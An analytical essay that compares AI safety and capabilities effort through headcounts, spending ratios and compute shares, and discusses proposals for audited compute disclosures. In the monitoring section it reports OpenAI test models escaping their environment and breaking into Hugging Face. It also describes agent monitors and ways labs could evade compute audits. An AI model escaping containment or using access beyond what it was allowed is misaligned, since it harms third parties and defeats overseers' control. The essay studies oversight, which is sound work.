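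Intelligibberish reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If hiring did follow the advertisements, about 245 of the 3,500 new employees would be researchers, some of them presumably in safety. If the safety staff stayed at 200, its share of the company would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%, even if OpenAI hired 3,500 salespeople and no capabilities researchers. Intelligibberish takes the expansion as a sign that the balance between capabilities and safety researchers is getting worse, but a plan for total staff can't show that.

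The share of staff working on safety is also hard to compare between companies, because they differ in which other work they do in-house. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to employ theirs. If all three had identical research departments, DeepMind would appear to have the highest safety share. xAI was advertising 27 jobs producing or labelling training data, work that the other companies mostly outsource, so its headcount includes people whom theirs would leave out.

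A better comparison group is the people who develop the models, including both researchers and the engineers who build training systems and data pipelines, whose jobs Denain and Hutcheson may have put in other categories. Suppose a third of OpenAI's 4,500 employees, or 1,500, develop or study models, including all 200 safety staff. The other 1,300 would outnumber the safety staff by 6.5 to 1, compared with 21.5 to 1 for everyone else at the company. The one-third share is an assumption that a careers page can't confirm, but the example suggests how much of Olson's imbalance could come from counting the people who sell and support the product.

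### Departures as evidence

People who think companies are neglecting safety often point to the researchers who have left. The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Goldman names eight of those who had gone, including the co-founder John Schulman. They followed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team until May.

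Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", rather than walking out together, as OpenAI turned towards products, although he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers.

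Losing nearly half of a group with such rare experience in a few months is serious. Still, Kokotajlo seems to have counted how many of an original 30 were left, which measures retention and leaves out new hires, who also affect the team's size. He had left OpenAI four months before he gave the count. Goldman adds that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work, and that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. Kolter said something similar in 2026, that other teams were doing some of the research of the dissolved superalignment and AGI readiness teams. A researcher who leaves OpenAI and continues the same work elsewhere is not a loss to the field as a whole.

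OpenAI's safety staff therefore has at least five published sizes:

| Date | Source of the count | Who is included | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Aschenbrenner | scalable alignment team | about 7 |
| Before the 2024 departures | Kokotajlo | staff working on AGI safety | about 30 |
| August 2024 | Kokotajlo | those of the 30 who remained | about 16 |
| September 2025 | McAleese | full-time technical safety teams | 15 |
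| 2026 | Kolter | all safety teams, including policy and investigations | about 200 |

Only the two figures from Kokotajlo cover the same group of people, so only the fall from 30 to 16 is much evidence of change over time. The full table doesn't show a single team that quadrupled, halved and then grew more than tenfold, even though the numbers follow that pattern from top to bottom.

More departures followed in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), published by Scripps News, reports that researchers responsible for safety guardrails publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other. According to Intelligibberish, one of them was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The same month, OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team and reassigned its members within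 the company. Sharma's letter is testimony about how Anthropic makes decisions, from someone in a position to know, and it would carry the same weight if his team had doubled in size that year. OpenAI lost a group with a particular task, but whether those seven people stopped working on safety depends on what they did next.

The most widely read resignation was Jacob Coxon's. He left Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that received 159 million views. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes him accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The quoted text gives no number of safety staff and no ratio. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, so in a headcount his departure would count as a loss to capabilities research. Evan Hubinger, who still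 leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He was judging the state of the research, as Aschenbrenner did in 2023.

### One safety count, six comparison groups

Each row of the table below compares McAleese's 600 technical safety FTEs with a different group. The second and third rows use Aschenbrenner's multiplier of about 3.3 researchers per ICML attendee.

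| Comparison group | Size | Ratio to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning researchers, Aschenbrenner's 2023 guess | 100,000 | about 165 to 1 |
| The same, scaled from ICML's 2026 attendance | about 76,000 | about 125 to 1 |
| The same, scaled from ICML's own count for 2021 | about 30,000 | about 50 to 1 |
| People attending ICML 2026, in person or online | about 22,800 | about 38 to 1 |
| All staff at four frontier labs, from Olson's count | about 11,000 | about 18 to 1 |
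| People doing most of the frontier algorithmic work, Aschenbrenner's 2024 guess | about 1,000 | about 1.7 to 1 |

Changing the comparison group can change the ratio by a factor of up to a hundred, compared with about nine for changing the definition of a safety researcher. Yet people who quote a ratio rarely defend their choice of comparison group.

The first row is the right comparison for the claim that safety is a small part of machine learning, and correcting the conference figure doesn't undermine that claim. The claim that safety research is falling behind frontier models needs a comparison group closer to the one in the last row, because those people determine how fast the models advance. But that row's ratio of 1.7 to 1 makes the position of safety research look better than it is. The figure of a thousand is a guess from 2024, and the labs have grown a great deal since. The row also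 compares people inside the labs with safety researchers who mostly work outside them, often without access to the newest models.

If only safety staff at the labs are counted, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 using Olson's count of 373 and about 12 to 1 using McAleese's count of 85. If the comparison group of a thousand has since doubled, the ratios are roughly 5 to 1 and 24 to 1.

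## Comparing money

Headcount ratios at least compare people with people, while spending ratios can compare a safety researcher's salary with the cost of a data centre's power supply. This is partly why the spending ratios people cite range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1.

### What can go on each side

Money for safety research comes from companies' budgets, philanthropists, governments and universities. Philanthropists publish many of their grants and sometimes invite applications from a whole field, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did in 2025 with its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. Governments pay for bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies publish very little about their safety budgets, which are probably the largest part of the total.

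A wiki page, EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, offers a breakdown for 2025:

| Source of safety money | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $400–700 million |
| Philanthropy | $150–250 million |
| Government | $100–200 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million |
| Total | $700 million to $1.25 billion |

The only support for these numbers is a general footnote that mentions published team sizes, the labs' public reporting and grant databases, so the figure for the labs is probably a headcount multiplied by a guess at the cost per person. Dividing it by Olson's 373 safety staff at four labs gives $1.1–1.9 million per person. The same page puts a senior lab researcher's pay at $800,000 to $2 million, so either most of the 373 earn much less than that or the estimate leaves out most of the compute they use.

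The capabilities side could include any of four quite different sums:

- Data-centre construction buys buildings, chips and power equipment, which last for years and can either train models or run them for customers.
- Company R&D pays for researchers and engineers, and for the compute they use in experiments and training.
- Investment raised is money from investors, which a company may spend over several years on anything from research to advertising.
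- Researchers' pay is one part of R&D.

These sums overlap. An AI company may use an investor's dollar to rent computing power from a cloud provider, which then spends it on a new data centre. Adding up investment, R&D and construction would count that dollar three times.

Some pairs match in kind and others don't:

| Safety side | A fair match | A poor match |
|---|---|---|
| A company's safety research budget | the rest of its R&D budget | its data-centre construction |
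| Grants for safety research | grants for AI research in general | investment raised by AI companies |
| Government safety institutes | public spending on AI research | private construction |
| Safety researchers' pay | capabilities researchers' pay | R&D budgets that include compute |

Data-centre construction has no real counterpart on the safety side, because hardly anyone builds data centres for safety research alone.

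### Where the well-known ratios come from

As early as 2017, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, an answer on an online forum, estimated that AI research received "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research. Its author thought it would be weird to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure the project does what it should. The estimate was a rough guess, but both sides of the comparison were research funding.

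The larger figures of 1,000 to 1 and 2,000 to 1 are usually linked to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Tristan Harris, who co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* also gives the 1,000 to 1 figure. It compares capabilities spending with alignment spending alone, so its ratio should be higher than one for all safety research.

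In two podcast interviews in April 2026, Harris cited Russell's estimate of a 2,000-to-1 gap between the money for making AI more powerful and the money for making it controllable, aligned or safe. In one, transcribed by Singju Post (2026), he described the gap as current. In the other, also transcribed by Singju Post, he said the figure was two years old. Neither passage includes the dollar amounts behind the ratio, so listeners can't tell whether the larger amount includes data centres.

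In the second interview, Harris also recalled a figure of $133 million for AI safety research organisations in 2025, which he said was less than the labs spend in a single day. If the 2,000 to 1 ratio applied to that sum, capabilities spending would be $266 billion a year. A total that large almost certainly includes construction. His comparison with a day's spending implies only a ratio above 365 to 1, and it seems about right. EA Crux Project's figures for revenue and losses imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together spend roughly $120 million a day, and adding Google DeepMind would probably take the total past $133 million. But this daily total covers everything the labs spend money on, including running models for customers, while the $133 million leaves out the labs' own safety teams.

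Moments later the host, Sam Harris (no relation), recalled someone in a film estimating that about 20,000 people work on AGI and about 200 on safety, and Tristan Harris agreed. That is a ratio of 100 to 1. If the spending ratio is also right, spending per person is 20 times as high for AGI as for safety, and chips and buildings would explain most of that difference.

An older figure from Tristan Harris is much lower. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, reports that he described a 30 to 1 gap between people publishing papers on capabilities and people publishing on safety. Because this ratio is based on people who publish and the 2,000 to 1 ratio is based on dollars, comparing them does not show that the gap has grown almost seventyfold.

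Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an interactive website about AI, puts the ratio of AI spending to safety spending between 200 to 1 and 1,200 to 1, depending on whether all of the big technology companies' capital spending counts as AI spending and whether their safety teams count as safety spending. By the wiki's estimates, leaving out the labs' $400–700 million reduces the safety total to $300–550 million, which makes any ratio about 2.3 times as high. The remaining difference, a factor of about 2.6, would then come mostly from how capital spending is counted.

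Globaia also states that the gap is accelerating. That could be true, but a range that varies sixfold depending on the definitions can't show it. Confirming it would require ratios calculated the same way each year.

### A ratio that its own figures contradict

One wiki page puts the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1, but it also lists capabilities investment as over $100 billion a year and safety spending as $250–400 million. These figures give a ratio of about 250–400 to 1. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require safety spending of only $10 million, or capabilities spending of at least $2.5 trillion.

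"Over $100 billion" could mean a ratio somewhat higher than 400 to 1, but not 25 times higher, as 10,000 to 1 would be. The mistake is easy to miss because both ratios sound enormous and few readers would do the division.

The related page from EA Crux Project gives a ratio of 100–150 to 1. It also uses capabilities investment above $100 billion, but its ratio differs because its safety total is larger, at $700 million to $1.25 billion. Dividing $100 billion by that total gives 80–143 to 1, so the published range is roughly right but slightly high at both ends.

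That page also estimates that pay for the safety workforce alone is $550 million to $1.3 billion a year, about as much as its total for all safety spending. If both estimates are right, almost nothing is left for compute, offices or administration. The page also cites a second model from the same project, in which current safety spending is about $500 million, which would make the ratio 200 to 1. All these numbers are probably the right order of magnitude, but they are too rough to quote as measurements.

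### Three ratios from recent figures

The most reasonable estimate of safety spending in 2025 is around $1 billion, including the labs' internal budgets. The $133 million that Harris recalled is a narrower figure for research organisations, so the two figures don't conflict.

Philanthropy may soon raise total safety spending. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He expects the amount to pass $1 billion a year soon and thinks it could reach several billion. If grants rose from the wiki's figure of about $200 million to $1 billion and nothing else changed, the total would go from just under $1 billion to about $1.8 billion.

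Much of the new money could come from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake that EA Crux Project values at about $130 billion. Giving 1% of that to safety each year would provide $1.3 billion, more than the wiki's highest estimate for the entire field. However, the foundation also funds other causes, and according to the wiki, its board may prefer to preserve its capital. A fall in the share prices of the companies building the most capable systems could also shrink safety budgets that depend on this money.

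On the other side, Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in the United States alone in 2026. For research spending, the wiki estimates that safety makes up 1–3% of the industry's R&D. For pay, one can combine the headcounts from earlier sections with the wiki's salary ranges. These figures give three very different ratios:

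| Comparison | Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI construction against all safety spending | over $600 billion | $0.7–1.25 billion | about 480–860 to 1 |
| Other R&D against safety R&D | 97–99% | 1–3% | about 32–99 to 1 |
| Pay of frontier researchers against pay of technical safety researchers | about $1.4 billion | about $235 million | about 6 to 1 |

The construction ratio divides a forecast for 2026 by safety spending for 2025. If safety spending grew in 2026 at the wiki's rate of 35–50%, the ratio would be about 320–635 to 1.

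The R&D ratio compares research spending with research spending, but it depends on a percentage that the wiki gives without a calculation. It is also close to the 2017 guess of 100 to 1. Both figures are too rough to show a trend, but they don't suggest that safety's share of research money has collapsed, even though spending on construction has grown enormously.

For the pay ratio, each of Aschenbrenner's thousand frontier researchers is assumed to earn $1.4 million, the middle of the wiki's range for senior researchers at labs. On the safety side, the 85 people McAleese counted at three labs are assumed to earn the same, and the other 515 or so to earn $225,000, the middle of the range for mid-level staff at safety organisations. The pay ratio is higher than the headcount ratio of 1.7 to 1 because labs pay much more, but higher pay doesn't necessarily mean that each lab researcher does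 more work.

Using construction spending instead of pay therefore raises the ratio about a hundredfold. The construction ratio is reasonable evidence of how much of the economy's money is going into AI, but it is far too high as a measure of research effort.

### Data centres that serve customers

The ratio is inflated partly because a safety researcher's salary pays for one year of work, while a data centre lasts for many years. If buildings and equipment last five years on average, $600 billion of construction comes to $120 billion per year of use, and the ratio to about $1 billion of safety spending falls from roughly 600:1 to 120:1.

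The rest comes from what the data centres do. Bove describes them as built to train and run AI, and running it includes answering customers' questions and writing their code. If half of the capacity served customers, only $60 billion a year would go towards developing models, and the ratio would be about 60 to 1. Half is only an assumption, and the actual split between research and customers may differ. With these two corrections, the construction ratio is within the range for R&D.

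A good reply is that serving customers also pays for faster progress in capabilities. Customers' payments help fund the next model, and high demand encourages investors to put in more. A company can also move chips from serving customers to training. In the second podcast interview, Harris went further, arguing that neither subscriptions nor advertising could earn back the money that AI companies have taken on, and that only replacing human labour could. If he is right, investors are building data centres largely in the hope of much more capable AI, not to serve today's customers.

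The reply is a good reason to cite construction when arguing about the commercial pressure behind AI, but construction still isn't research. Customer revenue from a data centre may eventually fund experiments, but those experiments will appear in the R&D budget, so counting the data centre as well would count the same money twice. That revenue also funds the labs' safety teams, so a comparison that counts indirect effects on capabilities research should also count them on safety research.

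### Calls for a third of R&D

Since R&D is the fairest basis for comparison, the best-known target for safety spending is a share of it. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023, later revised for *Science*), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and more than twenty co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. The same month, scientists from China and the West made a similar demand of leading AI developers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial talks, and they repeated it in Beijing in 2024.

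The co-authors argued that companies were putting vast resources into capabilities and far less into safety. The *Science* version cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The co-authors also listed research problems that they didn't expect greater capability alone to solve, such as overseeing systems that might deceive their supervisors, keeping models reliable in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how models reach their answers. Because nobody knew how long this work would take, they wanted it to start well before the most dangerous systems arrived.

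These are good reasons for spending much more than 1–3%, but they don't explain why the right share is a third and not a fifth or a half. The co-authors described a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, so the figure seems to be based on roughly balancing safety and capabilities spending, not on an estimate of what the research would cost.

Raising safety's share of R&D from the wiki's current figure of 1–3% to a third would mean multiplying safety budgets by about 11 to 33, if total R&D stayed the same. Capabilities spending would then be twice safety spending. A third would also be higher than the figures EA Crux Project gives for other industries, though it cites no sources for them. It estimates that safety takes 15–25% of pharmaceutical R&D, and that nuclear safety spending reached about a fifth of capabilities spending after the accident at Three Mile Island in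 1979. The same page says Anthropic spends 5–8% on safety, apparently of its R&D, and sets a target of 5–10% for the AI industry.

A company could also reach a third on paper without doing any new research. "Safety and ethical use" is a broad category, and training with human feedback could easily fall within it. A company that spent 3% of its R&D budget on clear safety work and 30% on such training could report 33%. A useful commitment would have to state which work counts and let outsiders check the accounts.

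Competition is a more serious obstacle. Bove reports Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A company that alone moved a third of its R&D to safety might face the same problem, so the target seems more realistic as a rule for all companies or an agreement among them than as one company's voluntary promise.

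Stanford economist Charles Jones bases his estimate of how much to spend on the value of the lives at risk. According to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum summary of his paper, US policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones concludes that the United States should spend 1–8% of its GDP each year on reducing AI's existential risk, which the summary gives as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. The ranges don't match, because if 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion.

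Even the lowest of these figures is around 300 times current worldwide safety spending. Jones's estimate depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce that risk, and both are very uncertain. But Jones is trying to work out how much safety is worth paying for, so the estimate would stay the same if the companies built no data centres, provided the danger did not change.

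## Comparing computing power

A bigger budget can hire more safety researchers, but at a frontier lab they also need time on the company's chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how researchers and compute depend on each other. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests, so without compute they can't find out which ideas work.

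Chips are scarce, so labs have to ration them between safety experiments and training new models. A lab decides how to divide its chips, while its headcount also depends on who applies, so compute is a more direct sign of its priorities. Even so, a small share of compute for safety doesn't prove neglect, because the safety researchers may have asked for little.

Compute is also easier to check than effort or intentions, at least in principle, because a company can log which chips each job uses and for how long. When Anthropic published figures on its own compute in September 2026, it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

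### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to that amount, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

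The wording was ambiguous. The 20% applied to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised quantity stayed fixed while the company's total grew. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate it. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply every year, it would have had 1,500 units over four years. The team would have received 80 units (5.3% of the total) at 20 units a year, or 20 units (1.3%) at 5 units a year. Both are far below a fifth of the company's compute, which is what many people probably took the pledge to mean.

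If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could even argue that it hadn't yet broken the pledge when it disbanded the team. Its refusals of the team's requests are better evidence of a compute shortage than the percentage it missed. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, the leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

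The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike made the same complaint under his own name after resigning in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Five sources said that the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and Altman soon returned. If so, part of the reason may be that Sutskever, the team's most influential member, had lost an internal fight. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the pledge may never have had much effect on how OpenAI divided its chips.

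OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, with rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". The passages that Kahn quotes from their reply don't mention the 20%. In a letter later in 2024, OpenAI wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was still keeping the pledge.

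That version fits poorly with an announcement about the Superalignment team. It would also make the pledge much easier to keep, because safety checks on current products and training with human feedback might count towards it. Outsiders can't test either version without a published breakdown of OpenAI's compute.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published part of such a breakdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) proposes that labs measure how much AI R&D AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how labs allocate their compute. It also gives Anthropic's current figures. Safety research took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. If everything else in R&D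 counts as capabilities research, the ratio of capabilities to safety compute is about 16 to 1.

The 6% is a share of Anthropic's AI R&D compute, not of all its compute, much of which serves customers. Anthropic excluded dual-purpose work and the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that check for dangerous or forbidden uses, and therefore called the estimate conservative. Excluding the classifiers makes sense in a measure of research, but excluding all dual-purpose work makes the figure a minimum for safety research.

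Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute doesn't directly measure effort. If 15% of a lab's researchers worked on safety and each used a third as much compute as a capabilities researcher, safety's share of R&D compute would be just under 6%. The caveat is reasonable, but a lab that gave its safety team too little compute could say the same thing. The Superalignment team's refused requests suggest that some safety research does need a lot of compute. To show that its safety researchers weren't short of compute, a lab would have to publish how much they had asked for as well as how much they got.

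News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI R&D done by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all AI R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work. Only IT之家's version measures safety's share, and it would make that share twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall.

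One week's figure from one company shows that a lab can measure the share of its compute used for safety research. It also gives a rough idea of that share at a company with a strong reputation for safety. It can't show a trend, and it depends on what else was running that week. If safety research used the same amount of compute but a large training run doubled all other use, the share would fall from 6% to about 3%. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if the labs coordinate to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor the measurements.

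Comparable figures from other labs are hard to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates compute use at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It divides this compute between R&D and inference (running finished models). Safety and capabilities experiments would both fall under R&D, so the estimates don't show what share goes to safety. Even if every lab published its safety share, the figures would be comparable only if the labs treated dual-purpose work in the same way.

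Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of its compute is within EA Crux Project's estimate that 5–8% of the company's spending goes to safety. But if safety researchers use less compute than their colleagues, safety's share of spending should be somewhat higher than its share of compute.

### Monitoring uses compute without being research

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered, and that it would not charge customers for the extra compute. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 20% pledge. In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) traces the monitoring system to two events. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI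 could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework.

With a monitoring overhead of 20%, every 100 chip-hours of covered work require another 20 for monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined 120. The overhead applies only to the covered work. If that was a tenth of what OpenAI runs, monitoring would add 2% to the company's total computing. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that monitoring untrustworthy models might take as much compute as running them, about five times the overhead of OpenAI's system.

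Designing a better monitor for AI agents is safety research, but running one is part of operating the models, even though it may prevent serious harm. Each new job needs the same monitoring, and most of this work is routine, though some of what monitors catch will interest researchers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, of which its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002%. If a lab counted all the compute behind such checks as safety research, the share of its compute credited to safety would rise whenever its agents did more work, even if its safety researchers learned nothing new.

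OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. A pause like this can raise the safety share by shrinking the rest of R&D. If a lab started at 6% and halved all its other R&D, its safety share would rise to about 11% without it doing any more safety research. The pause may still have made OpenAI's models safer, and it gave safety research more time relative to capabilities research.

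### How Dean and Larsen would audit a lab's compute

In November 2026, several people connected with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed turning one-off disclosures into audited accounts, with the immediate aim of helping to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan for a slowdown needs such accounts, unless it switches the chips off. For example, if labs agreed to delay using a new model in their own research, a lab could keep the agreement on chips that others can see and break it on chips that nobody monitors. Checking the agreement therefore requires accounting for the chips, even if the agreement never mentions compute.

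Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure in four steps. First, the company logs every job in a database, with the chips and hours it used. The other details depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | What the company would log besides chip type and time |
|---|---|
| R&D | the job's owner, its code and data, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
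| Serving customers | the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the text later feeds into training |
| Staff using models internally | the same, plus any R&D jobs launched along the way |
| Monitoring | the owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs under watch |

The company would also keep the text, unless it has promised not to. The links between jobs matter because an AI agent can start new jobs on its own. Without them, an ordinary internal chat could lead to a large training experiment that nobody traced back to the chat.

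Second, the company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and classifies each job as capabilities or non-capabilities. AI systems would do some of the classification, and people would do the rest. The company also estimates how much compute sits idle.

Third, it publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and estimated error rate. The report would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing in any one report, while a project that uses a hundredth has a 26% chance. This makes it hard to hide a large project under a false label for long if the descriptions are honest.

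Fourth, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to include these reports first in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law, and later in documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They concede that executives could still lie and that staff could hide work from their leaders. A company could also satisfy the measure without lying outright, for example by labelling capabilities work as something else or moving it onto outside computers. Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even then.

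### Where to draw the line around capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. The category includes training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and any internal use of models that supports these. They admit that the definition isn't crisp, but they mainly want it to keep companies from making large capability gains with non-capabilities compute.

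Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from a stricter rule that counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. This rule would be simple and hard to evade, but it would leave no room for safety research or for serving customers. They therefore propose exceptions for narrowly defined safety work and product development, but would drop one or both exceptions if they proved too hard to judge. They would rather wrongly count a harmless job as capabilities work than miss a capabilities job. Jobs that use little compute hardly matter under their approach, however a company labels them.

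That preference makes sense for limiting capabilities research, but using it to measure safety research gives too low a number, much as Anthropic's exclusions do. It could also discourage useful work, because under a cap on capabilities compute, a safety project that happened to make models more useful would compete for chips with the next big training run, while a purely defensive project would not.

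Reclassifying one job shows how much the line matters. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
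| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before the change, R&D uses 68% of the company's compute. If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, the safety share is 4 out of 68, or 5.9%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Suppose that one of the capabilities jobs uses 3% of the company's compute to train a model to follow its developers' instructions more reliably. The job makes the model safer, but customers will also like the result, so it counts as capabilities under Dean and Larsen's rule. If the company calls it safety research instead, without changing how it uses its compute, the safety share rises to 7 out of 68, or 10.3%, and the ratio of capabilities to safety compute falls from 16 to 1 to just under 9 to 1. Splitting the job evenly between the two categories gives a safety share of 8.1%.

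The same relabelling lowers capabilities R&D only from 64% to 61% of the company's compute. Small errors therefore matter much less when checking a cap on capabilities than when measuring safety's share. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could still confirm that capabilities had fallen from 66% to about 20%. But the error would be larger than all the non-capabilities R&D the company did before the cut. Their accounts could therefore be accurate enough to verify a slowdown but give only a rough idea of how much compute safety research receives.

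In the second column, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 5.9% to 37%, more than the one-third of R&D spending that Bengio and his co-authors asked for. Yet safety research gets only 2.75 times as much compute as before, because most of the change in its share comes from the cut in capabilities R&D. Of the 46 percentage points taken from capabilities, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to non-capabilities R&D. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to address the separate question of whether labs should find extra safety compute by serving customers less or by doing less capabilities research.

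Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15% on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think the cap would most likely not prevent AI systems from taking over, but would give time to put a more durable policy in place. They published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

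### A quarter of compute, and the nuclear comparison

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on LessWrong the same week, makes a less demanding proposal. Companies would commit now to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The share would keep rising after that. GPT-6 Astra, which ptd gives as the strongest public model at the time of the most damaging AI attack so far, scores 169. The post places AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210, so the commitment would take effect only shortly before that point.

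ptd derives the 205 by comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and that from that AI attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at roughly $3–6 billion. The smaller sum must double about seven or eight times to reach the larger. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, which adds 34–39 points to Astra's 169 and gives a range of 203–208.

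The 5-point figure comes from an older relationship between the index and the length of task that models can complete. ptd calls the step from task length to danger heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends heavily on it. The same calculation would put the trigger at 190–193 if danger doubled every 3 points, and at 238–248 if it doubled every 10 points, which is well past the level at which AI outperforms top experts.

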